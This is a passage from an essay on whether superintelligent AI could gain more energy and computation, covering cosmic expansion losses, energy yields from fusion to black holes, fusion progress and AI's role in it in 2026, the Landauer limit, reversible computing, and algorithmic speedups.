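The second column of galaxies comes from applying Ord's cube rule to the total of 20 billion. Estimates of reachable stars are no closer together, though they avoid the question of what counts as a galaxy. Arbital gives 4 × 10²⁰, and Ord gives 10²¹ to 10²³. The disagreement hardly matters for the argument about superintelligence, since even the lowest figure is 400 billion billion stars, and people use a tiny part of the light of one.

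### The cost of delay

The event horizon closes in by about one light-year a year, measured in comoving coordinates. Ord calculated that, as a result, about three galaxies pass permanently out of Earth's reach each year, though anyone living there can go on using them. After about 150 billion years, only the Local Group will remain within reach.

Three galaxies a year is an enormous loss, but it is only roughly one five-billionth of the total. Waiting a million years would mean losing 0.02 percent of the galaxies, and waiting 100 million years would mean losing 2 percent. The losses become serious only after about a billion years, when they reach 20 percent.

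The speed of the probes matters much more than how soon they launch. At a tenth of the speed of light, a civilization could reach only a thousandth of the matter that light could reach. In Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, an AI that found a way to launch probes at 80 percent of light speed instead of 50 percent could reach more than six times as many galaxies. An AI that started a thousand years sooner would gain about 3,000 galaxies out of 20 billion. Ord concluded that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it made spacecraft faster by even one part in five billion, or improved the chance of success by as much.

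So the amount of energy that anyone from Earth ever uses is not fixed in advance. It depends on when a civilization leaves and how fast it travels. The event horizon sets a maximum, which nobody can raise and which falls every year. In the sense of premise 4, an AI that reached a galaxy nobody else could have reached would only be redirecting energy that already existed. For people on Earth, though, it would add to the total, because without the AI they would have got nothing from that galaxy.

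Expansion could also waste the resources it reaches. *Space races*, a later paper from the same line of research, discusses an argument by the economist Robin Hanson, who called this "burning the cosmic commons". Hanson expected competition among settlers to favour those who spent more and more of their resources on moving on. Armstrong and Sandberg thought this less likely if probes flew straight to distant galaxies, since only one or two generations of settlers would separate Earth from the farthest colony, leaving little time for such habits to evolve.

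### Who has a claim on unused energy?

Even twenty billion galaxies hold a finite amount of energy, so an AI that takes energy nobody is using still appropriates part of a finite total. This objection is strongest when it concerns control over future energy. An AI that surrounded the Sun with collectors would take no energy from anyone now alive, but it would control the Sun's output from then on. If human energy use grew by 3 percent a year, people would want all of that output in about 1,040 years, and the AI's collectors would already occupy the orbits they needed. Settling a distant star raises the same problem, because whoever arrives first gets the star's finite stock of matter as well as its light. Aliens, if there are any within reach, might also have claims.

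Energy figures can't settle the ethical question of whether people who don't yet exist can have a claim on a star, but respecting such claims need not sacrifice much energy. If everyone agreed to leave other galaxies alone for a thousand years while they worked out a fair division, about one part in five million of the endowment would pass out of reach.

The agreement would have to include everyone capable of launching probes. Armstrong and Sandberg argued that even a civilization with no use for other galaxies might occupy them early, for fear that a breakaway group or a rival would get there first.

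## Could AI draw more energy from the same matter?

Bostrom's estimate of 10⁸⁵ future operations counts only starlight, which is a small part of the energy in a star. Any mass m has a rest energy of mc². If the Sun shines at its present rate for ten billion years, it will give off about 0.07 percent of its rest energy. An AI could therefore get more energy from the same matter if it found a way to release more from each kilogram.

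The yield of a process, η, is the share of the fuel's rest energy that it releases, so m kilograms of fuel give ηmc² joules. The yields below come from Gurses, who counts everything a process consumes as fuel, including the oxygen in a fire. The third column shows how much fuel each process would need to match the 600 exajoules that people used in 2025. One kilogram of fuel has a rest energy of about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, so a process that released all of it would need 6 × 10²⁰/(9 × 10¹⁶) kilograms, or about 6.7 tonnes. Hydrogen fusion releases only 0.71 percent, so it would need 6.7/0.0071, or about 940 tonnes of hydrogen.

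| Process | Yield | Fuel for a year of human energy use | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burning hydrogen in oxygen | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 37 billion tonnes | In use |
| Fission of uranium-235 | 0.092% | 7,300 tonnes | In use |
| Fusion of deuterium and tritium | 0.38% | 1,800 tonnes | Works in experiments, no electricity yet |
| Fusion of hydrogen into helium | 0.71% | 940 tonnes | Happens in stars |
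| Accretion onto a black hole without spin | 5.7% | 120 tonnes | Happens in nature, nobody can harness it |
| Spin of a black hole | up to 29% | 23 tonnes of the hole's mass | Theory allows it |
| Accretion onto a fast-spinning black hole | 32% | 21 tonnes | Happens in nature, nobody can harness it |
| Evaporation of a black hole | 100% | 6.7 tonnes | Theory predicts it, nobody has observed it |
| Annihilation of matter and antimatter | 100% | 6.7 tonnes, half of it antimatter | Happens in laboratories, no known natural supply |

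The energy yield from fusing hydrogen is about 40 million times the yield from burning it, while complete conversion of matter to energy would yield only about 140 times as much as fusion.

### Burning, fission and fusion

When hydrogen burns, electrons settle into lower-energy arrangements around the hydrogen and oxygen atoms. Forming each water molecule releases about 3 electronvolts (a unit of energy for single particles), but the molecule's rest energy, the energy equivalent of its mass, is about 17 billion electronvolts. Burning coal or oil releases a slightly smaller fraction of the rest energy. People get about 86 percent of their energy from fossil fuels, and by Gurses's figures, burning them consumes 1,700 tonnes of fuel and oxygen every second.

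Nuclear reactions rearrange protons and neutrons, which are bound far more strongly than atoms in molecules. A uranium-235 nucleus that absorbs a neutron splits into lighter nuclei whose parts are more tightly bound. The products weigh slightly less than the original nucleus and neutron, and the missing mass is released as energy. Fusion releases energy by joining light nuclei. Four hydrogen nuclei weigh about 0.7 percent more than the helium nucleus they form. The Sun fuses about 600 million tonnes of hydrogen a second, losing about 4 million tonnes of mass.

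Fusion and fission can't release more energy once matter has become iron and nickel, whose nuclei are the most tightly bound. Fusing hydrogen all the way to iron would release only about 0.9 percent of its rest energy, because the other 99 percent remains in the mass of the protons and neutrons.

These yields count the energy released, mostly as heat. Gurses puts the efficiency of fossil-fuel power stations at 38 percent and of nuclear ones at 33 percent, so better engines could at most roughly triple the electricity from the same fuel, while a new kind of reaction could increase it far more.

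### Controlled fusion in late 2026

Most planned fusion reactors would fuse deuterium with tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen, because the two react much more readily than ordinary hydrogen. Engineers measure progress by Q, the energy released by fusion divided by the energy used to heat the fuel. The National Ignition Facility in California, which uses lasers, first passed Q = 1 in 2022, according to POWER's *Research Brings Results in Search for 'Holy Grail' of Clean Energy*. It was still the only machine to have done so in August 2026. That month, *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026) reported that the American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems expected to start running a machine called SPARC within months. SPARC is a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which magnets hold the hot fuel away from the walls, and it is designed to reach a Q above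 10.

Shankland works for the company. Passing Q = 1 is also a long way from running a power station, since Q leaves out most of the electricity the machine itself uses. Nobody had generated electricity from fusion by November 2026, according to NDTV's *India's Big Ambition*. Volny's *Harmonogram fúzního reaktoru* gives the company's timetable as Q above 1 in 2027 and a 400-megawatt power station in the first half of the 2030s. India is aiming for a smaller pilot plant between 2040 and 2042. Alain Bécoulet, chief scientist of the international fusion project ITER, ruled out a fusion plant on the grid within the next five to ten years in remarks to the Financial Times, reported in Antena 3's *Miliarde de dolari pentru a prinde „Soarele într-o sticlă”*.

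AI has contributed to fusion research mainly by controlling the plasma, a hot gas that can become unstable within a few thousandths of a second. gHale (2026), in *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion*, reports that Princeton researchers tested a system called PACMAN in five experiments on a real fusion machine. People set the goals, and the software makes the split-second decisions. NS Energy's *AI Brings Smarter Control to Fusion* describes a controller that learned by trial and error in a simulated tokamak, then ran some of the magnets of DIII-D, a real tokamak in San Diego. DIII-D is nearly twice the size of the Swiss machine on which Google DeepMind had earlier shown that the method works.

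AI also helped settle an old question in the mathematics of fusion. In a steady plasma, magnetic forces balance the pressure everywhere, and the surfaces of equal pressure should be ring-shaped and nest inside one another. In 1967 the physicist Harold Grad conjectured that smooth solutions of this kind exist only in symmetrical shapes, apart from isolated exceptions. The conjecture mattered for stellarators, fusion machines with a deliberately twisted ring. Gómez-Serrano, Liehr and Taylor proved it false in *Counterexamples to Grad's conjecture* (2026). They planned the proof themselves, and language models filled in technical details and wrote a version that a computer could check.

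In *Analytic toroidal 3D MHD equilibria and steady Euler flows with invariant surfaces* (2026), Landreman used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro to find counterexamples with explicit formulas. One set comes from stretching a known symmetrical solution in one horizontal direction and squeezing it in the other. In the original solution, a point moving along a magnetic field line swings back and forth like a weight on a spring, at the same rate in both directions. Stretching and squeezing change the size of the swings but not their rate, so the forces still balance. In *Analytic non-axisymmetric 3D MHD equilibria without stellarator symmetry* (2026), Issan, Citrin and colleagues then used Google's Gemini 4 Argon to remove a symmetry that Landreman's solutions had kept. The model produced promising candidates within hours, according to TechRadar's *AI just found new solutions for magnetic fields in fusion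 reactors*.

Engineers can use these exact solutions to test reactor-modeling software, but they still have to build the reactors. Prabhat Ranjan, a plasma physicist who founded a fusion company, told NDTV that in India's plan "the hard part is engineering and procurement, not plasma physics." If the same is true elsewhere, AI has so far helped most with the easier part, the physics. A superintelligence that could also design and build the hardware might shorten the timetable considerably, though nobody has shown by how much.

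### Accretion and spin

Gravity can release more energy than nuclear reactions, and from any kind of matter. Gas falling towards a black hole usually has some sideways motion, so it spirals inwards through a disc. Friction heats the disc until it shines, and the gas sinks to the innermost stable orbit, then plunges into the hole with its remaining energy. Around a black hole without spin, matter in that orbit has √(8/9), or 94.3 percent, of the energy it had far away, so 5.7 percent has escaped as radiation. A spinning hole has stable orbits closer in, where matter has lost more energy. The yield reaches 32 percent at 99.8 percent of the maximum spin, which is about the fastest spin accretion can produce.

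A black hole's spin also stores energy. In a region just outside a spinning black hole, everything has to move around with the hole. The physicist Roger Penrose realized that if an object splits in two there, one piece can fall in on a path that reduces the hole's energy, while the other escapes with more energy than the original object had. The hole then spins more slowly and has less mass. Repeating this until the spin is gone releases up to 1 − 1/√2, or 29 percent, of the hole's original rest energy.

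Magnetic fields can also extract energy from a black hole's spin. Gurses cites simulations in which a spinning black hole released about 140 percent of the rest energy of the matter falling in. The extra energy came from the hole, so the yield stays below 100 percent if the mass the hole lost is counted as fuel.

### Why mining a black hole is slow

A black hole that has lost its spin and any electric charge would keep the rest of its energy forever if quantum effects didn't exist. Stephen Hawking showed that it should glow faintly, like a warm object, and slowly lose all its mass. Up to a constant factor, this takes a time of

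5120πG²M³/ħc⁴

for a hole of mass M. A hole as heavy as the Sun would take 10⁵⁷ times the present age of the universe, while a one-kilogram hole would vanish in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds. Somewhere between the two is a size that would make a useful furnace, turning any matter that fell in into radiation, but nobody has found such a small black hole or knows how to make one.

William Unruh and Robert Wald proposed a way to make a large black hole evaporate faster. Most of the radiation near its horizon falls back in, because only photons heading almost straight up escape. Unruh and Wald suggested lowering a box on a rope, filling it with this radiation and pulling it up. Each photon would bring no more energy than before, but far more photons would come out. They calculated that the hole could evaporate in a time proportional to its mass M instead of M³.

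Adam Brown, the physicist whose argument had given Noosphere89 doubts, found that no rope could be strong enough for this. *Tensile Strength and the Mining of Black Holes* (Brown, 2012) starts from a condition that all known matter obeys, which implies that a rope's tension can't exceed its mass per metre times c². Even flawless carbon nanotubes reach at most a hundred-millionth of this limit, but a uniform rope hanging down to the horizon would need all of that strength just to support itself. Cutting off the lowest part would let the rope carry a box, but only one that weighs no more than the missing piece.

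The same condition limits a box's width to about one wavelength of the radiation, so each rope can lift only about one photon in the time light takes to cross the hole. More ropes would speed up the work, but too many would collapse into a black hole under their combined weight. Lighter ropes could be used in greater numbers, but a rope that is too light melts in the radiation near the horizon. Brown found that the best compromise takes time proportional to M². Rockets, orbits and rigid shells can't replace the ropes, because none can hold a box steady closer than one and a half times the hole's radius.

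By Brown's formula, ignoring constant factors, mining a black hole as heavy as the Sun would take about 10¹⁵ times the present age of the universe. It would require more than 10³⁷ ropes, each weighing about 15 billionths of a gram per metre and strong enough to hold over 100 tonnes on Earth. The average power would be around 4 × 10¹⁴ watts, about 20 times human energy use but only a trillionth of the Sun's output. Brown also found that the boxes are unnecessary, because strings threaded through the horizon would carry the radiation out just as fast.

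Brown's result limits how fast the energy comes out, but not how much there is. It doesn't affect accretion or spin, because both work outside the horizon. It is also an example of an obstacle that intelligence can't remove, since a superintelligence could find the strongest possible material, but even that would be too weak for the original plan if Brown's condition holds.

### Releasing energy and getting work from it

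A yield of 100 percent doesn't mean that all the energy can do work. A black hole has a temperature T = ħc³/8πGMk and an entropy S = 4πkGM²/ħc, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Anyone who turns the hole into useful energy has to put at least that much entropy somewhere else. With surroundings at temperature T₀, this means giving up at least T₀S as waste heat, which leaves at most

Mc² − T₀S

as work. Multiplying T by S gives exactly Mc²/2, so if the surroundings are as warm as the hole, half of its energy can do work. Reilly and Lloyd likewise put a black hole's free energy at exactly half its total.

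The share is larger for a small, hot hole in cold surroundings. For a hole as heavy as the Sun, it is zero at present. Such a hole is at about 6 × 10⁻⁸ K and the sky is at 2.7 K, so the hole absorbs more radiation than it emits. The radiation that Brown's ropes brought up would be just as cold, and nobody could run an engine on it until the universe had cooled below that temperature. The hole could still be useful as a cold place to put waste heat.

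When a particle meets its antiparticle, their whole rest energy is released, but no one has found a natural supply of antimatter worth collecting, so people would have to make it. Making a proton and an antiproton takes at least 2mc², where m is the mass of a proton. Annihilating them returns at most the same amount, and neutrinos, which pass through almost everything, carry off about half of it. Manufactured antimatter is therefore a very wasteful way to store energy. It could still be useful as rocket fuel because it holds so much energy in so little mass.

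Making a small black hole would take energy, as making antimatter does, but once the black hole existed, it could convert ordinary matter, which is plentiful, into energy. It would be a new source of energy if it converted enough matter to release more energy than it took to make.

### Physical totals and usable totals

The physical total of energy in a body of matter is its rest energy, mc², which doesn't depend on what anyone knows. The usable total is the part people can turn into work with the methods they have. The discovery of fission added no energy to the uranium in the ground, but it let people get millions of times more energy from a kilogram of uranium than from a kilogram of coal. Physicists once thought that gravitational contraction powered the Sun, but it was already running on fusion, which supplies more than a hundred times as much energy.

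Premise 3, that intelligence creates neither energy nor matter, is therefore true of the total that exists, but people live on the part they can use, which discoveries have already increased enormously. An AI that made fusion practical would increase it again, for everyone with access to the reactors, by releasing energy already in seawater.

Using fuel at a low yield also leaves most of its energy for later. Fusing a tonne of hydrogen produces about 993 kilograms of helium, which still has 99.3 percent of the original rest energy. Anyone who later learned to use a black hole could drop the helium in and get nearly as much energy as from the hydrogen. Early fusion would therefore be a real loss to anyone who had only fusion reactors, but a small one to anyone with better methods.

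A defender of the argument can reply that a mass m can yield at most mc² of energy. Gurses notes that local conservation of energy rules out a yield above 100 percent if all the mass a process consumes counts as fuel. Any further energy would have to come from somewhere other than rest mass, perhaps from the expansion of the universe. If the reachable mass is finite, so is its rest energy, whatever an AI invents. The highest yields may also be out of an AI's reach, since theory allows them but no one has shown how to build the machines.

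This reply supports premise 1 but not the claim that only redistribution is left. Converting matter completely into energy would release nearly ten billion times more energy per kilogram than burning fossil fuels. A civilization that already had hydrogen fusion could increase its energy per kilogram at most about 140-fold, enough for roughly 170 years of growth at 3 percent a year.

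## Could AI get more computation from each joule?

Making computers more efficient could yield a far larger gain than replacing fusion with complete conversion of matter into energy. Today's logic gates use about 500,000 times the minimum energy physics requires to erase a bit, and a gate that erases no information has no fixed minimum.

### The cost of erasing a bit

In 1949 John von Neumann suggested that every logical operation must release about kT of heat, where T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that only operations that destroy information must release heat in this way. Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whatever it held before, so two possible starting states end up as one. The laws of physics never merge two states of a closed system, so the difference between them must end up in the surroundings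 as extra entropy.

The minimum cost follows from the link between heat and entropy. A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has an entropy of k ln 2, and erasing it brings that to zero. Under the second law, the surroundings must gain at least as much. Since heat Q carries entropy Q/T, the heat has to be at least

kT ln 2

The Landauer limit is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. At 300 K, about room temperature, it is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At 2.7 K, the temperature of the cosmic microwave background today, it is 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules, about 110 times less. Experimenters have approached the limit by moving a microscopic bead into one of two wells, and they got closer the more slowly they moved it.

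A refrigerator can't lower the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. Erasing a bit in a cold machine releases less heat, but moving that heat into a warm room takes work, and that work also becomes heat. Even with an ideal refrigerator, the total comes to kT ln 2, where T is the temperature at which the heat finally leaves, in this case that of the room.

To benefit from the cold sky, then, a computer has to radiate its heat at a low temperature, but cold surfaces radiate very little. By the formula Gurses uses, radiating 10²⁶ watts (about a quarter of the Sun's output) at 300 K takes a sphere with a radius of 130 million kilometres, slightly less than the Earth's distance from the Sun. At 30 K, where erasing a bit takes a tenth as much energy, the radius is 13 billion kilometres, about three times Neptune's distance from the Sun. At 3 K it is a quarter of a light-year. Even a sheet of carbon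 one atom thick covering a sphere that size would weigh more than eight Earths.

### How far today's chips are from the limit

A standard high-performance logic gate takes 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules of electricity to switch. Gurses estimated that the world uses 2.3 joules of primary energy (energy before conversion into electricity) for each joule of electricity it delivers. Each switch therefore takes about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules of primary energy, which is about 520,000 times the Landauer limit at room temperature and about 57 million times the limit at the temperature of the present sky.

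Since 1950, the energy per switching operation has fallen by 11.7 orders of magnitude, about five of them from making the parts smaller, but progress has slowed. Computations per joule doubled every 1.6 years between 1946 and 2009, but only about every 2.6 years since 2000. Closing a 520,000-fold gap would take 19 doublings, or about 50 years at the more recent pace. The chip industry's own roadmap projects slower progress, with the energy per switching operation in 2033 at about half its 2023 level. At that rate, closing the gap would take 190 years.

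Ordinary gates waste energy because they store a bit as electric charge and discard the charge whenever the bit changes. The stored energy has to be well above kT, or random heat would flip the bit. A switch that ran ten trillion times a second for roughly the age of the universe without one such error would need an energy barrier of about 71 kT, a hundred times the Landauer limit. A gate that discards the barrier's energy every time it switches can't be that reliable and use much less energy. But a switch that changes slowly enough can recover most of that energy, so this limit applies only to gates that discard it.

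Living cells already use energy much more efficiently than transistors. The ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, uses about 32 times the Landauer limit for each bit of the genetic message it translates. The comparison is loose, because following a template doesn't require erasing information. Still, reliable molecular machines can evidently work on about one seven-thousandth of the energy that a logic gate uses.

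### A 2023 estimate of what superintelligence would need

In 2023 Stiefel and Coggan argued that the inefficiency of computers made superintelligence highly unlikely in the foreseeable future. They started with the 12 watts that a human brain uses and multiplied by 2.7 × 10¹³, their estimate of how much more energy computers need for the same work. They then multiplied by 8 billion, the number of people whose combined intellect the machine would have to match, and by 3, because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. The result was 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts. A machine that only had to outdo one person would still need 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States.

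Nearly all of this comes from the factor of 2.7 × 10¹³, which they based on a supercomputer simulation of 10 million mouse neurons in great biological detail. They scaled the simulation's power use up to a human brain, then multiplied by 30,000 because it ran 30,000 times slower than real neurons. Their inputs give a factor about four times smaller. The calculation assumes that a machine as intelligent as a person must do as much computing as a detailed simulation of a person's brain. They explicitly ruled out shortcuts through clever programming.

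AI has since advanced by taking such shortcuts. The language models that found new solutions to the equations of fusion plasmas in 2026 did not simulate biological neurons. Stiefel and Coggan's formula gives 3.2 × 10¹⁴ watts for a machine that only matches one person. The world's data centres averaged 5.5 × 10¹⁰ watts in total in 2025, according to Gurses. That is about 6,000 times less, and the data centres were also doing plenty of other work.

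Even if the estimate is correct, it applies only to the hardware of its day. Stiefel and Coggan accepted that superintelligence was possible in principle, and their higher figure is only 2 percent of the Sun's output. If gates ran at the Landauer limit, the lower figure would fall to about 4 gigawatts, which a few large power stations could supply.

### Computing without erasing

Since the Landauer limit applies only to erasure, a computer that erased nothing would not be subject to it. An AND gate has two inputs and one output, which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. An output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs, so the gate loses information. A Toffoli gate keeps both inputs and flips a third bit if they are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it becomes the AND of the other two. Applying the gate again restores the original bits.

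Reversible gates can carry out any calculation, but they leave behind intermediate results, and erasing those would use energy. In 1973 the physicist Charles Bennett found a way to undo them without erasing them. The computer runs forwards, keeping every intermediate result, and copies the answer into blank memory. It then runs backwards through all its steps, which returns the rest of the memory to its starting state. Only preparing the memory for the input and the answer has to use energy.

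This takes about twice as many steps and requires memory for the intermediate results. According to Reilly and Lloyd, a computer that clears and reuses memory along the way needs only a constant multiple of the usual amount, but has to recompute some results. *RENESIS* (2026), which describes software for converting ordinary circuits into reversible ones, lists the extra wiring, unwanted outputs and undoing steps that the conversion adds. It also notes that when a gate of this kind does erase a bit, it loses the full energy of the stored charge, which is far more than kT ln 2. A chip that is only partly reversible therefore still wastes much of the energy that an ordinary chip does.

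Reversible computers also have to run slowly. Pushing a calculation forwards at a finite speed causes a kind of friction, and Bennett and colleagues note that the energy lost to it per operation is inversely proportional to the time the operation takes. At half speed, each operation wastes half as much energy. The chip also performs half as many operations per second, so its power falls to a quarter. Hannah Earley, co-founder of Vaire Computing, a London company that makes reversible chips, described the same trade-off to the science site FirstPrinciples. Two chips at half speed can do the work of one at full speed on half the power, and by the same rule a thousand chips at a thousandth of the speed would need a thousandth of the power. An AI with plenty of material could save a great deal of energy this way, except on calculations that it couldn't split among many chips.

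### The cost of correcting errors

Slowing down can't bring the cost to zero, because computers make mistakes. When a computer corrects a flipped bit, it has to get rid of the information about which bit was wrong. Reilly and Lloyd calculated that an error with probability ε per operation adds an entropy of

ΔS = k[ε ln(1/ε) + (1 − ε) ln(1/(1 − ε))]

and that removing it takes free energy of at least TΔS. The free energy used therefore grows in proportion to the number of operations, however small ε is. A computer could keep a record of its errors instead of erasing them, but it would then need more and more blank memory, and blank memory is itself a supply of negentropy.

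Their argument rules out unlimited error-corrected computing on a finite supply of free energy, but each operation can use very little energy. With one error in ten billion operations, TΔS is about 3.5 billionths of the Landauer limit, so the computer could perform about 290 million operations with the minimum energy needed to erase one bit.

Much lower error rates may be possible, because heat flips bits exponentially less often as the barrier between 0 and 1 gets higher, and a reversible computer can recover the barrier's energy. In *Landauer-Limited Dissipation in Quantum-Flux-Parametron Logic*, Herr (2025) modelled a chip with a billion superconducting devices and found that even the worst device would make only about one error in 10³¹ operations. That figure covers only errors from heat and imperfect manufacture, so stray radiation and worn-out parts would add more.

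Slowing an operation down reduces the energy lost to friction, but Bennett and colleagues point out that if errors occur at a steady rate over time, it also leaves more time for one to happen. The energy used per operation is then a/τ + bτ, where τ is the time the operation takes, a measures friction and b measures the error rate. This is lowest, at 2√(ab), when τ = √(a/b), and running any slower wastes energy. Better hardware can reduce both a and b, but nobody knows how to make either of them zero.

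### What experimental chips have achieved

Vaire's first test chip, Ice River, raises and lowers its voltages gradually and recovers part of the energy with a circuit that works like a pendulum. In an August 2025 test, it used about 30 percent less energy than a regular chip doing the same calculation, or did about 1.4 times as much computation per joule, according to *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* in Science News. Earley told eeNews Europe that the chip's logic was deliberately simple because the company had put most of its effort into the energy recovery (*vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50 of energy*). In calculations reported in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026), another design loses about one thirtieth of the energy that enters the circuit. A working chip that matched this would save far more energy than Ice River did.

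Superconducting circuits have come much closer to the Landauer limit. They carry current without resistance, but the ones in these experiments must be kept at about 4.2 K, where the limit is 4 × 10⁻²³ joules. *Demonstration of Superconductor Shift Registers with Energy Dissipation Below Landauer's Thermodynamic Limit* (Tolpygo, Golden and Semenov, 2025) describes a ring of 256 superconducting junctions that carried bits as small magnetic vortices. Moving a bit past one junction took less energy than the limit, provided each lap lasted at least 0.7 billionths of a second. Landauer's rule allows this because the ring moves information without destroying it.

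Moving data is the simplest operation a computer performs, and every more complicated one depends on it. Tolpygo and colleagues also built a ring containing components meant for reversible logic, but each move in it used at least 16 times the Landauer limit. They suspect that the vortices lost energy at the joints between different sections. They have shown that moving data can take less energy than the Landauer limit, but have not yet shown this for logic.

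*Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit* (Fridman, Keren and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory bit made from a single vortex in a thin niobium film, which can rest in either of two neighbouring spots. Moving the vortex back and forth with an alternating current took as little energy as four times the Landauer limit per cycle. But erasing a bit means moving the vortex to a chosen spot without knowing where it started, and the team only simulated that. TechRadar's *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* gives their estimate as about five times the limit. It also reports that one of the paper's three reviewers recommended against the final version because the team had inferred the work rather than measured it.

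Cooling offsets much of the gain. An ideal refrigerator uses about 70 joules of work to remove one joule of heat at 4.2 K, while a large helium plant uses about 230. With such a plant, an operation that dissipates exactly the Landauer limit at 4.2 K uses about three times the room-temperature limit in total. Gurses added the energy used for cooling to measurements of superconducting logic and found that its primary energy use was 1.9 to 4.9 orders of magnitude above the room-temperature limit. Ordinary gates are 5.7 orders above that limit, so superconducting ones could do between 6 and 6,000 times as much computation per joule, depending largely on the refrigerator.

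Chip area is another obstacle. In Herr's model, circuits with realistic manufacturing flaws came within a factor of seven of the Landauer limit, but Herr estimated that they would perform about 1,000 times fewer operations per second than conventional superconducting circuits of the same area.

### Waiting for a colder universe

The sky cools as the universe expands, so erasing a bit should take less energy over time. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) used this to propose that astronomers may see no aliens because the aliens are dormant. They called this strategy aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot summer.

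If all the heat goes into a sky at temperature T, an energy supply E allows at most E/(kT ln 2) bit erasures. In about 1.4 trillion years, the sky will reach a final temperature of around 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K, which depends on the universe's accelerating expansion. Each joule would then allow up to 10³⁰ times as many erasures as it does under today's 2.7 K sky. At the final temperature, the rest energy of the Earth would allow more erasures than the rest energy of the whole observable universe would today.

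But nobody could get the full gain in a reasonable time, because a working computer gives off heat and must be warmer than the sky to lose it. Sandberg and colleagues worked through three cases for a civilization the size of a supercluster of galaxies, about 160 million light-years in radius. The last column shows today's sky temperature, 2.7 K, divided by the temperature at which the civilization computes.

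| Working temperature | Time needed | Total erasures | Gain over erasing at 2.7 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ K | 10³³ years | 10⁹⁰ | 360,000 |
| 10⁻⁸ K | 5.7 × 10⁴⁴ years | 10⁹³ | 270 million |
| 10⁻³⁰ K | 10¹⁷ years for each erasure | 10¹¹⁵ | 10³⁰ |

The paper gives 10⁸⁰ for the warmest case, but its figures for power, temperature and duration imply 10⁹⁰. Sandberg and colleagues considered 10⁻⁸ K more realistic than the coldest case, because quantum effects replace heat as the main source of memory errors at about that temperature. Protons may also decay, possibly after around 10³⁴ years. If they do, the computers' matter would not last long enough for the two colder cases, and the gain would stay below a million.

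Bennett and colleagues replied that the heat needn't go into the sky at all, because matter today can absorb a great deal of entropy before its differences in temperature and other imbalances even out. In their example of an engine running between two bodies, if each body has heat capacity C and they start at temperatures T₁ and T₂, the engine can pay for

(C/k ln 2) × ln[(T₁ + T₂)²/4T₁T₂]

erasures. For two blocks of rock of about a kilogram each, one at 600 K and the other at 300 K, this comes to about 10²⁵ bits. The temperature of the sky isn't in the formula, so waiting would not improve the result.

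Erasing bits this way doesn't spoil the later opportunity either. The energy stays in the two blocks as heat, and once the sky is colder than they are, an engine between the blocks and the sky can power more erasures. If matter with heat capacity C has reached a uniform temperature T_R and the sky is at T, the number is

(C/k ln 2) × [T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T)]

At that stage, a civilization would gain by waiting for the sky to cool before running the engine. The gain grows roughly as 1/T, whereas a civilization that kept running the engine during the slow cooling would gain almost nothing from it. But Bennett and colleagues concluded that a civilization has a reason to wait only once it controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every imbalance within it.

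The reply removes the reason for staying inactive now, but most of the eventual gain remains. When the sky is very cold, the formula gives roughly the stored heat divided by kT ln 2, the count Sandberg and colleagues used. A civilization with perfect insulation would still do most of its erasing at the end. But insulation might not last that long, and Bennett and colleagues doubted that the gain would survive a more realistic model, since no insulation is perfect and matter exchanges heat with the sky more and more slowly as the sky's radiation thins.

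An AI in the solar system would have no reason to wait before using sunlight, because any sunlight that isn't caught escapes into space. A less comforting point in the reply is that a cooling sky gives a civilization an extra incentive to take control of as much matter as possible, even matter that is lukewarm and inert today.

### How far efficiency can stretch a fixed supply

A stock of free energy F can power F/c operations, where c is the average free energy each operation uses up. Even if physics fixes F, c could still fall a great deal. Reducing the energy use of ordinary logic to the Landauer limit at room temperature would multiply the computation from each joule by about 520,000. With no increase in power, that would let computation grow at 3 percent a year for about 445 years, or at 15 percent a year for about 94 years. Colder radiators could multiply the computation from each joule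 by at most another factor of 110 while the sky is at its present temperature.

Beyond that, only reversible computing or a colder place to put the heat could help. Reversible computing might multiply the total by a further factor of many millions, but friction and errors keep c above zero, so a finite stock of energy still allows only a finite number of operations. Gurses gives a ceiling of about 5 × 10¹²² for operations that erase information, based on how much entropy an accelerating universe can absorb.

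These gains apply only to energy used for computing. Data centres use so little of the world's energy that making them half a million times more efficient would have freed less than 1 percent of the 2025 supply for other uses, such as heating homes or growing food. The saving would be much larger if AI used most of the world's energy, provided it didn't use the saved energy for more computation.

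## Could better algorithms and designs do more with the same computation?

An algorithm is a step-by-step method for solving a problem. Two algorithms for the same problem can need very different numbers of operations, the steps of a useful calculation. If a computer has enough energy for B operations and a task takes N of them, it can do the task B/N times. Halving N doubles that number, just as halving the energy per operation would.

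One example is the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal such as a sound recording into its frequencies. The direct method takes about n² operations for n samples, or 10¹² for a million samples. In 1965 Cooley and Tukey published the fast Fourier transform, which reuses intermediate sums. It takes about n log₂ n operations, or 20 million for a million samples, so the same machine could compute the transform about 50,000 times as often.

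### Gains and floors

In autumn 2026, AI systems found faster algorithms for several problems that people had been stuck on for decades. One of these problems, 3SUM, is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method sorts the list and then, for each number, searches inwards from both ends for a pair that cancels it, which takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents an algorithm, discovered by Anthropic's model Claude, that takes about n^1.9992 steps.

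Ignoring constant factors (fixed multipliers that depend on the algorithm and the machine), the new method divides the work for a list of n numbers by n^0.0008. For a trillion numbers, that saves about 2 percent. Halving the work would require a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers, far more than all the matter in the observable universe could store.

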